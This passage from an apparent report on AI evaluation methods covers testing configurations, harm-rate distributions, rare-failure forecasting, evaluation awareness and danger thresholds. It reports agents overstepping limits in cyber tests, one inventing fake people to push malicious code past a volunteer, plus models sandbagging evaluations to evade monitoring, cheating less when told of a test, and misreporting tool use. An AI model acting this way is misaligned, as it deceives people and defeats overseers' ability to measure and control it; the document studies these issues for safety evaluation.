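The starting access is the hardest to classify. A real attacker might buy stolen access to a network, which would be the attacker's choice. Here the advantage came from a fault in the simulated network's router, so it belongs to the environment. Thesis9 reports that AISI will test two starting points separately in its next version, one outside the network and one with a foothold inside.

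The December result nearly establishes the worst case on this network for an attacker who has the model without its cyber safeguards. The observed success rate is already 100%, so a better scaffold could make the attack cheaper or faster but could hardly make it succeed more often. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", which makes sense for harder networks.

The worst that someone could do with the public version remains unknown. In OpenAI's tests, 8.5% of the jailbreak requests got through Astra's refusals. The chance of taking over the network could be lower than that, because the safeguards have many chances to stop a 15-hour attack, or higher, because an attacker can keep trying different jailbreaks. To find out, AISI would have to rerun Zero Energy with the safeguards on and a red team trying to get past them.

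The result also doesn't show that the models could take over a well-defended company. The missing security team may matter most, because evasion may not be improving as fast as the skills that Zero Energy tests. On Irregular's evasion tests, GPT-6 Astra scored 52%, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%, even though it did better at attacking networks and finding flaws. Irregular also found that Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. This need not contradict AISI's result, because Zero Energy was missing some protections and the setup error made it easier still.

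### When the tests reached real people

To measure what an attacker could do, evaluators had been switching off safeguards and, in some tests, giving agents access to the live internet. In July 2026 this went wrong at AISI. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 of these runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the internet, aimed at real people and organisations.

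Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two. In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the volunteer whose approval it needed. The volunteer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but wrote that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

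AISI was measuring capability, but the incident is also evidence about propensity, because nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone. The configuration contributed, since AISI had disabled the filters against misuse and hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe it could solve the task only by going beyond its intended scope. But agents sometimes behaved this way even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

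By these figures, Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21%, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35, or 3%. These rates are poor estimates of how often the models would do so elsewhere. The runs weren't independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. AISI also says it can't yet tell when the agents understood that their actions were real.

Other evaluators had similar trouble. Anthropic reported four incidents in tests built by one outside partner. The partner had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected it to the internet. The models were also running without their usual cyber safeguards. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes a test in which the name of a fictional company happened to match a real web domain. In a small fraction of cases, models considered attacking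 the real domain.

These incidents delayed evaluators' work and restricted how they could run tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most of its testing around the start of October. By then it had tightened controls on internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran, and changed how it designs them. Later that month, US agencies led by CISA and the NSA published voluntary guidance on securing test environments, according to Johnson's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026).

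CyberScoop reports that OpenAI said it would assess outside testers' requests to turn on internet access. This is a sensible precaution, but it gives a developer some control over the configuration outsiders use to judge its model. If OpenAI turns down a request, the evaluator should say so, because readers might otherwise assume the evaluator chose to test offline.

### Can an offline test stand in for an attacker?

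Zero Energy had no internet access at any point. Almost any real attacker would have it, so an offline test doesn't fully reproduce their configuration. How much this matters depends on whether the model succeeds.

An attacker with internet access can choose not to use it, so the attacker's most dangerous configuration is at least as dangerous as the most dangerous offline one. When GPT-6.2 Astra takes over a network offline, the lack of internet access is no reason to doubt that an attacker with the same model could do it. GPT-5.6 Sol's offline failures are much weaker evidence of what an attacker could do, because an attacker might have used the internet to find a missing tool or read about an unfamiliar system.

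Evaluators can restore some of what agents lose without internet access. AISI had allowed access in July so that agents could download tools, but an evaluator can install the likely tools in advance, along with technical manuals and lists of known software flaws. AISI is also building finer controls meant to keep its tests realistic while limiting what an agent can reach. An agent might still need something nobody thought to provide, so the evaluator should look for failed downloads and searches before concluding that the model lacked the ability.

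People are harder to replace. Many real attacks begin by fooling an employee, but Zero Energy has no employees. The July runs suggest this gap is important, because agents turned to deceiving strangers on their own initiative. An evaluator could simulate the employees, perhaps with other AI models, but a model's success at fooling them would be uncertain evidence that it could fool humans.

Simulations can also show what agents tend to do. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on simulated software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models. A low rate in such a test would be harder to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 because of better training or because of awareness of being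 tested. If awareness explains the improvement, good behaviour in a simulation may not carry over to the live internet, and evaluators now have fewer safe ways to check.

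## Can a report cover the whole range of realistic configurations?

A worst-case result describes what people could do if they deliberately chose the most dangerous configuration. A developer deciding whether to release a model also needs to know how much total harm ordinary use will cause. To estimate that, the developer needs the configuration distribution, which is the set of configurations in real use, each weighted by how often it occurs. Developers can already estimate this distribution fairly well for ordinary chat, but doing so for agents and very rare harms is much harder.

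### Building the distribution

An evaluator with access to usage records could proceed like this:

1. List the configurations in use and group similar ones into *cells*. The consumer app with web search might be one cell and a coding agent another. Versions of a model that differ only in their safeguards, such as the two in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), need separate cells.
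2. Estimate each cell's share of use, w(c). The shares add up to 1.
3. Draw requests at random from those that people send in each cell. People ask a coding agent for different things than they ask a chatbot, so one list of questions won't do for both.
4. Run the model on these requests in the cell's configuration and grade the results. The harm rate h(c) is the fraction that are harmful.
5. Report the average, the spread, a high percentile and the worst cell.

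The average is H = Σ w(c) · h(c), summed over all the cells. Suppose there are only three:

| Cell | Share of use | Harm rate | Harmful events in 100 million uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 90% | 0.01% | 9,000 |
| Less common | 9.9% | 0.1% | 9,900 |
| Rare | 0.1% | 20% | 20,000 |

The average harm rate is about 0.039%, or about 39,000 events in 100 million uses. The rare cell causes just over half of them. An evaluator who tested only the common configuration would predict 10,000 events, about a quarter of the actual number.

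A harm rate of 20% is high but plausible. Claude Mythos 5 went out of bounds about that often in AISI's July tests, which Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also examines. Few customers have a model with live internet access and no cyber safeguards, so a report on typical use would omit that configuration.

Each of the four numbers has its own use:

| Number | Value in the example | What it is for |
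|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.039% | Forecasting the total number of harmful events |
| Spread (weighted standard deviation) | 0.63 percentage points | Checking whether the average describes most cells |
| 99th percentile | 0.1% | Finding the harm rate that 99% of use doesn't exceed |
| Worst cell | 20% | Deciding where to add safeguards first |

Here the spread is 16 times the average, a sign that the risk is very uneven. The 99th percentile misses the rare cell because 99.9% of use happens in the other two. Evaluators should choose the percentile before seeing the results, because otherwise they can pick one that reveals or hides the rare cell. The report should also give the worst cell's share of use next to its harm rate, since a 20% harm rate matters much less in a configuration that ten people use.

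### Different wordings of the same request

Researchers have studied wording for longer than most other parts of the distribution because it is easy to vary. Early work surveyed in *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) found that small changes in prompt format could move LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy by up to 76 points. For GPT-3.5, the median gap between the best and worst formats was 6.4 points, across 320 formats and 53 tasks. These were capability tests, so *EvalSafetyGap* treats the results as a reason to check whether safety scores are also sensitive to format, without assuming that they are.

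*Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (2024) proposed reporting the distribution of scores over many prompt templates, including its percentiles. With 100 templates and 1,000 questions, testing every combination would take 100,000 runs. The paper's method is meant to estimate the distribution from less than 5% of those runs.

Some of the early variation came from the scoring. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 templates, and found that rigid scoring methods often failed to count correct answers that were worded unexpectedly. When a language model judged the answers instead, the scores varied much less and the models' ranking was more consistent.

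The judge's prompt can also change the measured rate of harmful responses. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) gave one judge model 12 versions of its instructions, and the measured rate for DeepSeek V3 ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. An evaluator who wants to know how the tested model's configuration affects this rate therefore has to keep the judge and its prompt fixed and check the judge's verdicts against human ones.

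In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) gave five models 370 harmful requests, each in five forms: the original English, a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of the two languages, and an indirect question. Averaged over the models, the rate of unsafe answers was between 8% and 13% in every form.

But the requests that got unsafe answers varied with the wording. Depending on the model, 5–13% of the requests got a safe answer in the original wording and an unsafe one in at least one other. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe answers to 14.9% of the requests in the original wording, more than in any other single wording, but to 27.8% in at least one of the five. Zhou and colleagues also repeated the original wording five times with two of the models, at temperature zero, and found no new unsafe answers, so the differences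 came from the wording.

If each user sends a request once, the stable averages suggest that testing a single wording would predict the number of harmful events reasonably well. It would be worse at predicting which requests are dangerous, or what someone could get by rephrasing. The five forms also aren't a sample of how people write. Nobody knows how often users choose each one, and three of the four rewordings relied on the same Chinese translation software. The models, including GPT-4o, are now old.

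### Replaying real conversations

Developers can test a model on real user conversations instead of guessing how people will write. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. The company takes a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, removes identifying details, and cuts each conversation off after a user message. An unreleased model then writes the next reply. Automated graders search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour and measure how often known kinds occur. After release, OpenAI runs the same graders on real traffic to check its predictions.

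Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half between models, the method correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 84% of the time. For disallowed content, OpenAI also compared the method with its usual test, a collection of prompts that had caused trouble before. The usual test gave the right direction 54% of the time, little better than chance, while the replayed conversations did so 92% of the time.

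A much simpler forecast is that the rates will not change. For GPT-5.4, replaying conversations beat that forecast in only 11 of the 20 categories, and its overall score was no better. But it beat the simpler forecast in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least half, which is where a developer most needs a warning.

Its largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. OpenAI predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, and the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real product, rather than to the use of old conversations. They estimate that the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold if the simulation had copied the product perfectly. Realistic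 requests are therefore not enough if the tools and settings around the model differ from those in the real product.

The study also covers only part of ChatGPT's use. It excludes business accounts, the API, the coding agent Codex and conversations with attached files, and it examines one reply at a time. Agents are harder to replay because their actions change files and websites, and letting an untested model repeat those actions on live systems is risky. In a separate experiment with about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff, another model simulated the tools' responses. A third model then tried to tell the real sessions from the simulated ones. At first, it mistook the simulation for the real session 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the simulator had the original session, a copy of the code and records of past tool calls.

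### Harms too rare to sample

In the three-cell example, a random sample of 10,000 uses would include about ten from the rare cell, with roughly a 14% chance of no harmful event among them. *Stratified sampling* avoids this by drawing a chosen number of uses from each cell, then weighting the results by each cell's share of use. With 1,000 uses from the rare cell, the evaluator can expect about 200 harmful events, which gives an estimated harm rate of 20%, give or take 2.5 points. Multiplying that rate by the cell's 0.1% share gives its contribution to the average.

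This works only if the evaluator knows which cells to sample more heavily. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations, scattered across ordinary use, has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to forecast such failures from tests in which none occur. They measure each request's *elicitation probability*, p, the chance that a single reply shows the unwanted behaviour. Even a request the model almost always refuses can have a p slightly above zero. They convert p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), fit a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of the number of requests, and extend it.

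For example, suppose that one request in 100 has a p of at least one in a million, or 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, or to two-thirds of its size. The method assumes that it shrinks by the same factor with each further tenfold increase in requests, to about 2.7 for 10,000 requests and 1.8 for 100,000. The most dangerous of 100,000 requests should then have a p of about 1.7%, even though no request in the test came close to that.

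When Jones and colleagues used 900 requests about dangerous substances to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, about a third of the forecasts were too low. They also applied the method to configurations, with 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. They forecast the highest chance that any of these prompts would make Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose a misaligned answer, such as one that gave it more power, with an average error of 5 percentage points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had also written the system prompts, so the result shows that the method works for varied configurations, but not how often real businesses would see such behaviour.

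The forecasts assume that later requests come from the same distribution as the test. They fail if people change how they use the model, or if attackers adapt to its refusals.

Another approach, called importance sampling, is to make the rare behaviour more common and then correct the estimate for the change. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) alters a model's internal signals to create an unsafe version, then samples replies from it. Each harmful reply x gets a weight of p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is the original model's probability of producing it and q(x) is the unsafe version's. A reply that the unsafe version gives half the time and the original gives once in 10,000 tries has a weight of 1/5,000. Averaging the weights over all samples, with harmless replies counted as zero, estimates the original model's harm rate. With 500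 samples, the method could estimate harm rates of about one in 10,000.

Angell and colleagues also found that trying each request only once can miss many harmful replies. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely reply, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests. With 10,000 random samples per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful reply. Innocent rewordings of a request changed the probability of a harmful reply by orders of magnitude, so even a precise estimate for one wording doesn't give the rate in real use.

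Importance sampling requires the original model's probabilities, which outsiders usually can't get for closed models. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) use a method that needs only the model's replies. They start with random prompts, keep those that produce the most extreme results, generate similar prompts and repeat. If each of four rounds keeps the top tenth, the last group represents the most extreme 1 in 10,000 prompts. They used as few as 200 runs to estimate how often models, including GPT-5.4, produce wastefully long answers. But they built their prompts from another model's vocabulary, and they warn that the probabilities don't estimate how often users get such answers.

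An evaluator who relies on these shortcuts may also see plenty of bad replies without seeing the kinds that users will get. In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) generated a billion replies from a small model to learn what its rare behaviour looked like. They then tested several ways to produce more of it, including the kind of steering that Angell and colleagues use. No method was both efficient and faithful to the behaviour they had observed. Prompting and steering soon stopped improving. Fine-tuning on genuine examples came closer, but only after about a million runs, most of them needed to find the examples.

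### Who knows the shares?

All these averages depend on usage data, which outsiders rarely have. One substitute is WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 with people who got free access to ChatGPT in return for sharing their chats. When Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three newer models, the predicted rates of misbehaviour were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 when they used OpenAI's recent data. The WildChat predictions were also right about which of two models would misbehave less in 64% of comparisons. WildChat is useful to an auditor who has no other data, but it may work less well for other companies' models, and its old chats contain little about agents.

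An outside evaluator can also publish each cell's harm rate, along with averages for several stated sets of shares. In the example, halving the rare cell's share to 0.05% lowers the average to about 0.029%, and doubling it to 0.2% raises it to about 0.059%. Readers can see how much the average depends on the guess that the rare cell accounts for one use in a thousand, and a hospital or bank can calculate an average from its own shares.

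Even the developer's shares go out of date, because news, school holidays and new features change what people ask. Williams and colleagues found that for many kinds of misbehaviour, the rate varied more while one model was in service than it changed when the next model arrived, although updates to the system prompt may explain some of this. They suggest sampling from the most recent traffic. After release, the developer can run the same measurements on new conversations and correct the published figures.

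New products are harder because there are no past conversations to sample. If a chatbot can now spend a user's money, we can learn little from last month's chats about what it will do with that ability. A small beta test can give a first estimate, which the developer should label as provisional.

Other configurations are never listed because nobody intended them, such as the accidental internet access behind Anthropic's four incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of tests where it thought Claude could have had such access, but this missed some tests where Claude did have it. The company later searched roughly 481 million transcripts and had Claude review 9.2 million of them. The wider search found no more incidents as serious as the first four. Searching records this way is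 expensive, but evaluators can't find unintended configurations by sampling from a list that omits them.

The number of runs needed to test the cells on the list is also a problem. Five system prompts, three sets of tools, three token budgets, two levels of safeguards and ten languages make 900 cells. Showing that the harm rate in a single cell is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs without a harmful event, or 2.7 million runs for the whole grid. Estimating the average harm rate takes far fewer. The precision of that estimate depends mainly on the total number of runs, so 10,000 uses drawn according to each cell's share of use give about as good an estimate with 900 cells as with three. Only the search for the worst cell requires testing them all, and evaluators can start with the cells where they expect high harm rates.

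Attackers look for the worst configuration, however small its share of the distribution, so a report on the distribution should also include a worst-case result. The Frontier Model Forum similarly advises testing both intended use and adversarial exploitation.

### When the model recognises the test

An evaluator can copy every setting and still get the wrong answer if the model behaves differently in tests. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to decide whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of transcripts from each kind of conventional test as tests, often because of obvious clues such as exam-style questions. It labelled only 5.4% of real conversations as tests, and the rate for replayed conversations was close to that.

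Replaying real conversations removes most of the clues that a model is being tested, but real conversations seldom contain the situations that worry evaluators most, such as an agent with a chance to disable its own monitoring. Evaluators have to invent those situations, which makes them easier to recognise as tests. Awareness of being tested is also hard to measure. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) measures both how often a model mentions a test without prompting and how well it can tell tests from real use when asked. For comparison, AISI collected transcripts of its own staff using a coding agent for real work.

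A model can also suspect a test without mentioning it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports such cases, found by translating the internal signals of Claude Opus 4.6 into text. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists among its limitations that awareness of tests may be more common than the company believes.

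Anthropic reported how often awareness of being tested seemed to affect the behaviour of Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal signals reviewed transcripts from automated audits, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the signals connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. By this measure, awareness shaped the model's behaviour in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

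In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema, a writer on the forum LessWrong, objects that the company barely estimated the direction or size of awareness's effect on the model's behaviour. The criticism seems right, because the 43% figure alone can't be used to correct a harm rate. Suppose awareness prevented all misbehaviour in that 43% of transcripts and had no effect in the rest, and that the two groups were otherwise alike. The true rate would then be about 1.75 times the measured one (1/0.57). If the model was most suspicious in the situations where it would otherwise have behaved worst, the error could be far larger.

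A test can also overstate harm. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* reports that some models comply more readily with harmful requests when they detect a test, possibly because nothing real seems to be at stake. The paper measures this effect by changing the internal signals linked to test awareness and comparing how the model behaves.

A cruder way is to tell the model it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice took a coding environment designed to tempt models to cheat and added one line saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. These results, which peralice calls tentative, come from a single artificial environment. Even the 34% may be lower than the rate in real use, because Fable 5.2 could have suspected a test without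 the added line.

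## Which configuration should decide whether a danger threshold is crossed?

Developers test for dangerous capabilities largely because they have promised stronger protections once a model reaches a danger threshold. However many configurations an evaluator has tried, the developer must make three decisions to act on the results. These decisions are easy to confuse because people often base them all on the same score.

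| Decision | Configuration to test | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| *Ruling in*: the model has crossed the threshold | Any configuration that someone in the threat model could use | Genuine success at the dangerous task, or at one that is at least as hard |
| *Ruling out*: the model has not crossed it | One at least as good as those people could build, with refusals removed | Failure after a thorough search, with room to spare |
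| *Checking the safeguards*: the model is safe enough to release anyway | The product as people will get it, under attack | A low enough risk of severe harm with the safeguards on |

### When one success is enough

An evaluator can show that a model crosses a danger threshold without finding the best configuration. If the model performs the dangerous task with a simple scaffold and a small token budget, a longer search can't reverse that finding. It therefore makes sense to start with simple, low-compute configurations and stop as soon as one succeeds.

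OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two danger levels. A model at the "High" level significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, which for OpenAI means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A model at the "Critical" level creates a new kind of threat. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it meets either of these conditions:

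- With tools but no human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks.
- Given only a high-level goal, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets.

GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at this level. It scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks from known flaws, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers during training. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws in the JavaScript engine V8 that had become known more recently. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it escaped the sandbox of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to go from an ordinary user's rights to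 full control.

The benchmark results come from a version with access to Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's programme for defensive security work, rather than the default product. Such results are suitable for showing that a model crosses a danger threshold, because some customers will have that access and a thief with the weights would face none of the product's limits.

It is less clear that the tasks match the threshold. One browser and one operating system may not count as "many" systems. Irregular found that Astra couldn't break into fully hardened targets, which raises the question of how well defended OpenAI's targets were. AISI's December test, in which Astra took over a simulated company network, is closer to the second condition, though that network lacked some protections. OpenAI based its decision on all of its evidence together. A single success is enough only if the threshold concerns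 something that is dangerous even if it happens once. If the threshold includes a word like "many" or "reliably", the evaluator needs repeated successes on different targets.

Some tests can't show that a model has crossed a danger threshold, because they are easier than the dangerous task. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* notes that certain evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that passing them doesn't establish that it has.

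### What the main texts require

A failed search is evidence against an ability only if the search would probably have found it. Companies and regulators have therefore had to decide how good a search must be, and four texts give different answers.

OpenAI's framework is still version 2, from April 2025, but the company said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current in December. The fourth text is Appendix 3.2 of the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice.

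| Text | Configuration for ruling a model out | Reason | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The most capable settings, a version that almost never refuses, the best available scaffolds, and fine-tuning if the company will release the weights | To approximate what the adversary in the threat model could get out of the model | The size of the margin for later improvements |
| Google DeepMind | "Appropriate" scaffolding, computing and other additions | To cover the systems that people will probably build with the model | What counts as appropriate, and the size of the safety buffer |
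| Anthropic | None fixed in advance | AI is developing too fast to specify the evaluations | The choice of configuration, which the company makes as it goes |
| EU code | Elicitation that matches both the relevant misuse actors and the expected use | Attackers and ordinary customers may build different systems around a model | How to find out what the misuse actors can do |

OpenAI is the most specific about settings. It bases the evaluator's effort on the access adversaries will have, and it requires a new assessment after a significant change in how people can use the model, such as a new fine-tuning service.

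The EU code's two requirements can lead to different configurations. Suppose the threat model describes a criminal who could build only a simple scaffold, while the developer plans to sell a coding product with an excellent one. An evaluator who matched only the criminal's skill would use the simple scaffold, even though the criminal could subscribe to the product. Matching the expected use as well means also testing with the product's scaffold. It also covers harms that need no attacker, such as an agent that damages its user's files.

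Google DeepMind accepts that others may put much more effort into eliciting dangerous abilities than it does in its evaluations, and concludes that those evaluations must be conservative. It makes an exception for AI research, because it doesn't expect anyone else to try much harder than Google to speed up research with Google's models. It may therefore look at how much its models have accelerated its own work, in addition to running tests. This reasoning is good as long as the company is the most skilled user of its models. Months of daily use by hundreds of researchers is a longer search than any evaluator could carry out. But this evidence comes late, only after the model is in use.

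Anthropic's policy describes potential attackers in more detail than it describes the tests. Its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons concerns a well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. Asking a model a few questions at default settings could not rule out that it would help such a team, so the threshold does limit which configurations are good enough. However, the policy's main text sets no standard for elicitation. Instead, Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, in which it presents its evidence and argues that the remaining risk is acceptable.

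In its August 2026 report, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning abilities to act undetected. It also makes claims about the models' propensities and about how likely its protections are to prevent a catastrophe. It lists as a limitation that the models may have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes. Because the case rests on several claims, it depends less on a single search that failed to find a capability, but each claim still needs evidence from a suitable configuration.

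An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company release a model under its existing protections if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. That rule implied a margin but didn't specify its size. The present approach avoids a fixed list of tests, which would go out of date and give developers something to train for, but outsiders can't tell in advance which result would change the company's decision.

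Vague wording is common. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) graded 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria, before Google DeepMind and Anthropic published their current versions. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Even a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 39% on risk analysis and evaluation, which includes setting thresholds.

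Stelling and colleagues want companies to pair a measurable indicator of how dangerous a model is with one of how well the protections work. If the danger indicator passes a set level, the protections must reach a corresponding level. The danger indicator has to include its configuration, because a score on a hacking test isn't a fixed measure of danger if the company can choose the token budget afterwards.

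*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found provisions on elicitation in only seven of 12 company policies. This matters more now that some frameworks have legal force. According to Stelling and colleagues, California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, but it remains unclear what counts as a violation. It would be hard to prove that a company had failed to use "appropriate" scaffolding. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April update, similarly criticizes the framework for relying on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

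OpenAI and Google DeepMind agree that refusals shouldn't count as evidence that a model is below a danger threshold. OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses, and Google DeepMind defines its critical levels as those at which a model could pose a heightened risk without mitigations. Counting refusals would make the reasoning circular, since a company could place a model below the threshold because its safeguards work, then conclude that the model doesn't need them.

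### Acting before the evidence is complete

Evaluators often can't tell whether a model crosses a danger threshold by the time the company has to act. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company could not rule out that Astra was Critical. OpenAI tightened security, paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet the new requirements, and began monitoring all of the model's work as an agent. It confirmed the Critical rating 25 days later, on 1 September.

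Simple decision theory can show when this kind of precaution is worthwhile. Let p be the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, given the evidence so far. If the company adds protections and the model hasn't crossed, it pays the cost of a false alarm, F. If it doesn't add them and the model has crossed, the result is a miss, with cost M. The expected cost of adding protections is (1 − p)F, and the expected cost of not adding them is pM. Adding them is better when

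pM > (1 − p)F, which is the same as p > F / (F + M).

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the company should act once the probability that the model has crossed the threshold exceeds 1/21, or about 5%, rather than wait until crossing is more likely than not.

M counts only the harm that the protections would prevent. If they would prevent only half the harm, M falls from 20 to 10 and the company should act at about 9%. The rule only compares having these protections with not having them, so weaker protections raise the probability at which the company should act, even though they may sound like a reason for more caution. If neither option is acceptable, the company needs better protections or shouldn't release the model.

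The configuration enters through p. Suppose that evaluators begin with a 30% probability that the model has crossed, and that a search would find the dangerous ability with probability s if the model had it. After a failed search, Bayes' rule gives

p = 0.3(1 − s) / [0.3(1 − s) + 0.7].

The table applies this to three invented searches, all of which found nothing.

| Search | Chance of finding the ability if it is there (s) | Chance that the model has crossed, after the failure (p) | Add protections, with costs of 1 and 20? |
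|---|---|---|---|
| Default settings | 20% | 26% | Yes |
| A week of elicitation | 80% | 8% | Yes |
| A search that matches the attackers | 95% | 2% | No |

All three evaluators could truthfully report that they found no dangerous capability, but only the last result justifies leaving the protections out. With these numbers, leaving them out requires a search with at least an 88% chance of finding the ability if the model has it. A test at default settings would rarely be good enough unless the model was already very unlikely to have crossed the threshold.

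The value of s is hard to know, but evaluators can estimate it by trying their search on models trained to hide an ability and seeing how often the search finds it. The results so far don't justify assuming that s is close to 100%.

Deliberate underperformance could lower the measured score further. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could underperform on evaluations without detection. This weakens the case for ruling out any threshold that Astra hasn't visibly crossed, but it doesn't affect the finding that Astra is Critical in cybersecurity, because a model can't produce a working attack by underperforming. Under OpenAI's framework, evaluators can respond to underperformance by using elicitation that overcomes it or by assuming a conservative upper bound on what the model could have scored.

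### How large should the margin be?

A *safety margin* is the gap between the score at which a company acts and the score it considers dangerous. Suppose a model scores 35 on a test with a danger threshold of 50. If better elicitation later added 20 points to the scores of earlier models, the same improvement would take this one to 55. The evaluator therefore can't rule out that the model could cross the threshold, and the company should have planned to act at a score of 30 or lower.

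Using the average past gain as the margin isn't cautious enough if the gains varied. Suppose they averaged 20 points with a standard deviation of 6 and roughly followed a bell curve. A model that scores 35 needs a gain of only 15 points to reach the threshold of 50, and it has about an 80% chance of getting it. If missing a crossing is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the chance should be kept to about 5%. That requires a margin of about 30 points, so the alarm should be set at a score of 20.

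The margin should cover only improvements the evaluator hasn't already made. If the 20 points came from a better scaffold and the new test already uses that scaffold, adding another 20 points would count the same gain twice. But a margin based on past gains may be too small if newer models benefit more from extra compute. An evaluator with results from only two or three earlier models has little basis for a precise figure and should probably choose a wide margin.

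The time until the next test matters too. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" meant to go off if a model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. It may lower them or test more often if progress speeds up. If a model that sets off an alert turns out to be far from the critical level, the company may also move the alert threshold. This is reasonable when further tests show that the original test was too easy. Without such evidence, moving the threshold would remove the safety margin just when it had started to matter, so the company should publish its reasons.

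OpenAI treats the result of any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on capability, and its governance framework promises "appropriate safety margins". It has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold without direct evidence, because it couldn't rule out that the model had. This policy provides a margin even without a number, but a company can apply it consistently only if it has decided how much evidence is enough to rule out a crossing.

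### The case against acting early

Companies can fairly complain that if an evaluator uses every available method, adds a generous margin and acts on a 5% chance that the threshold has been crossed, they will often pay for protections they didn't need.

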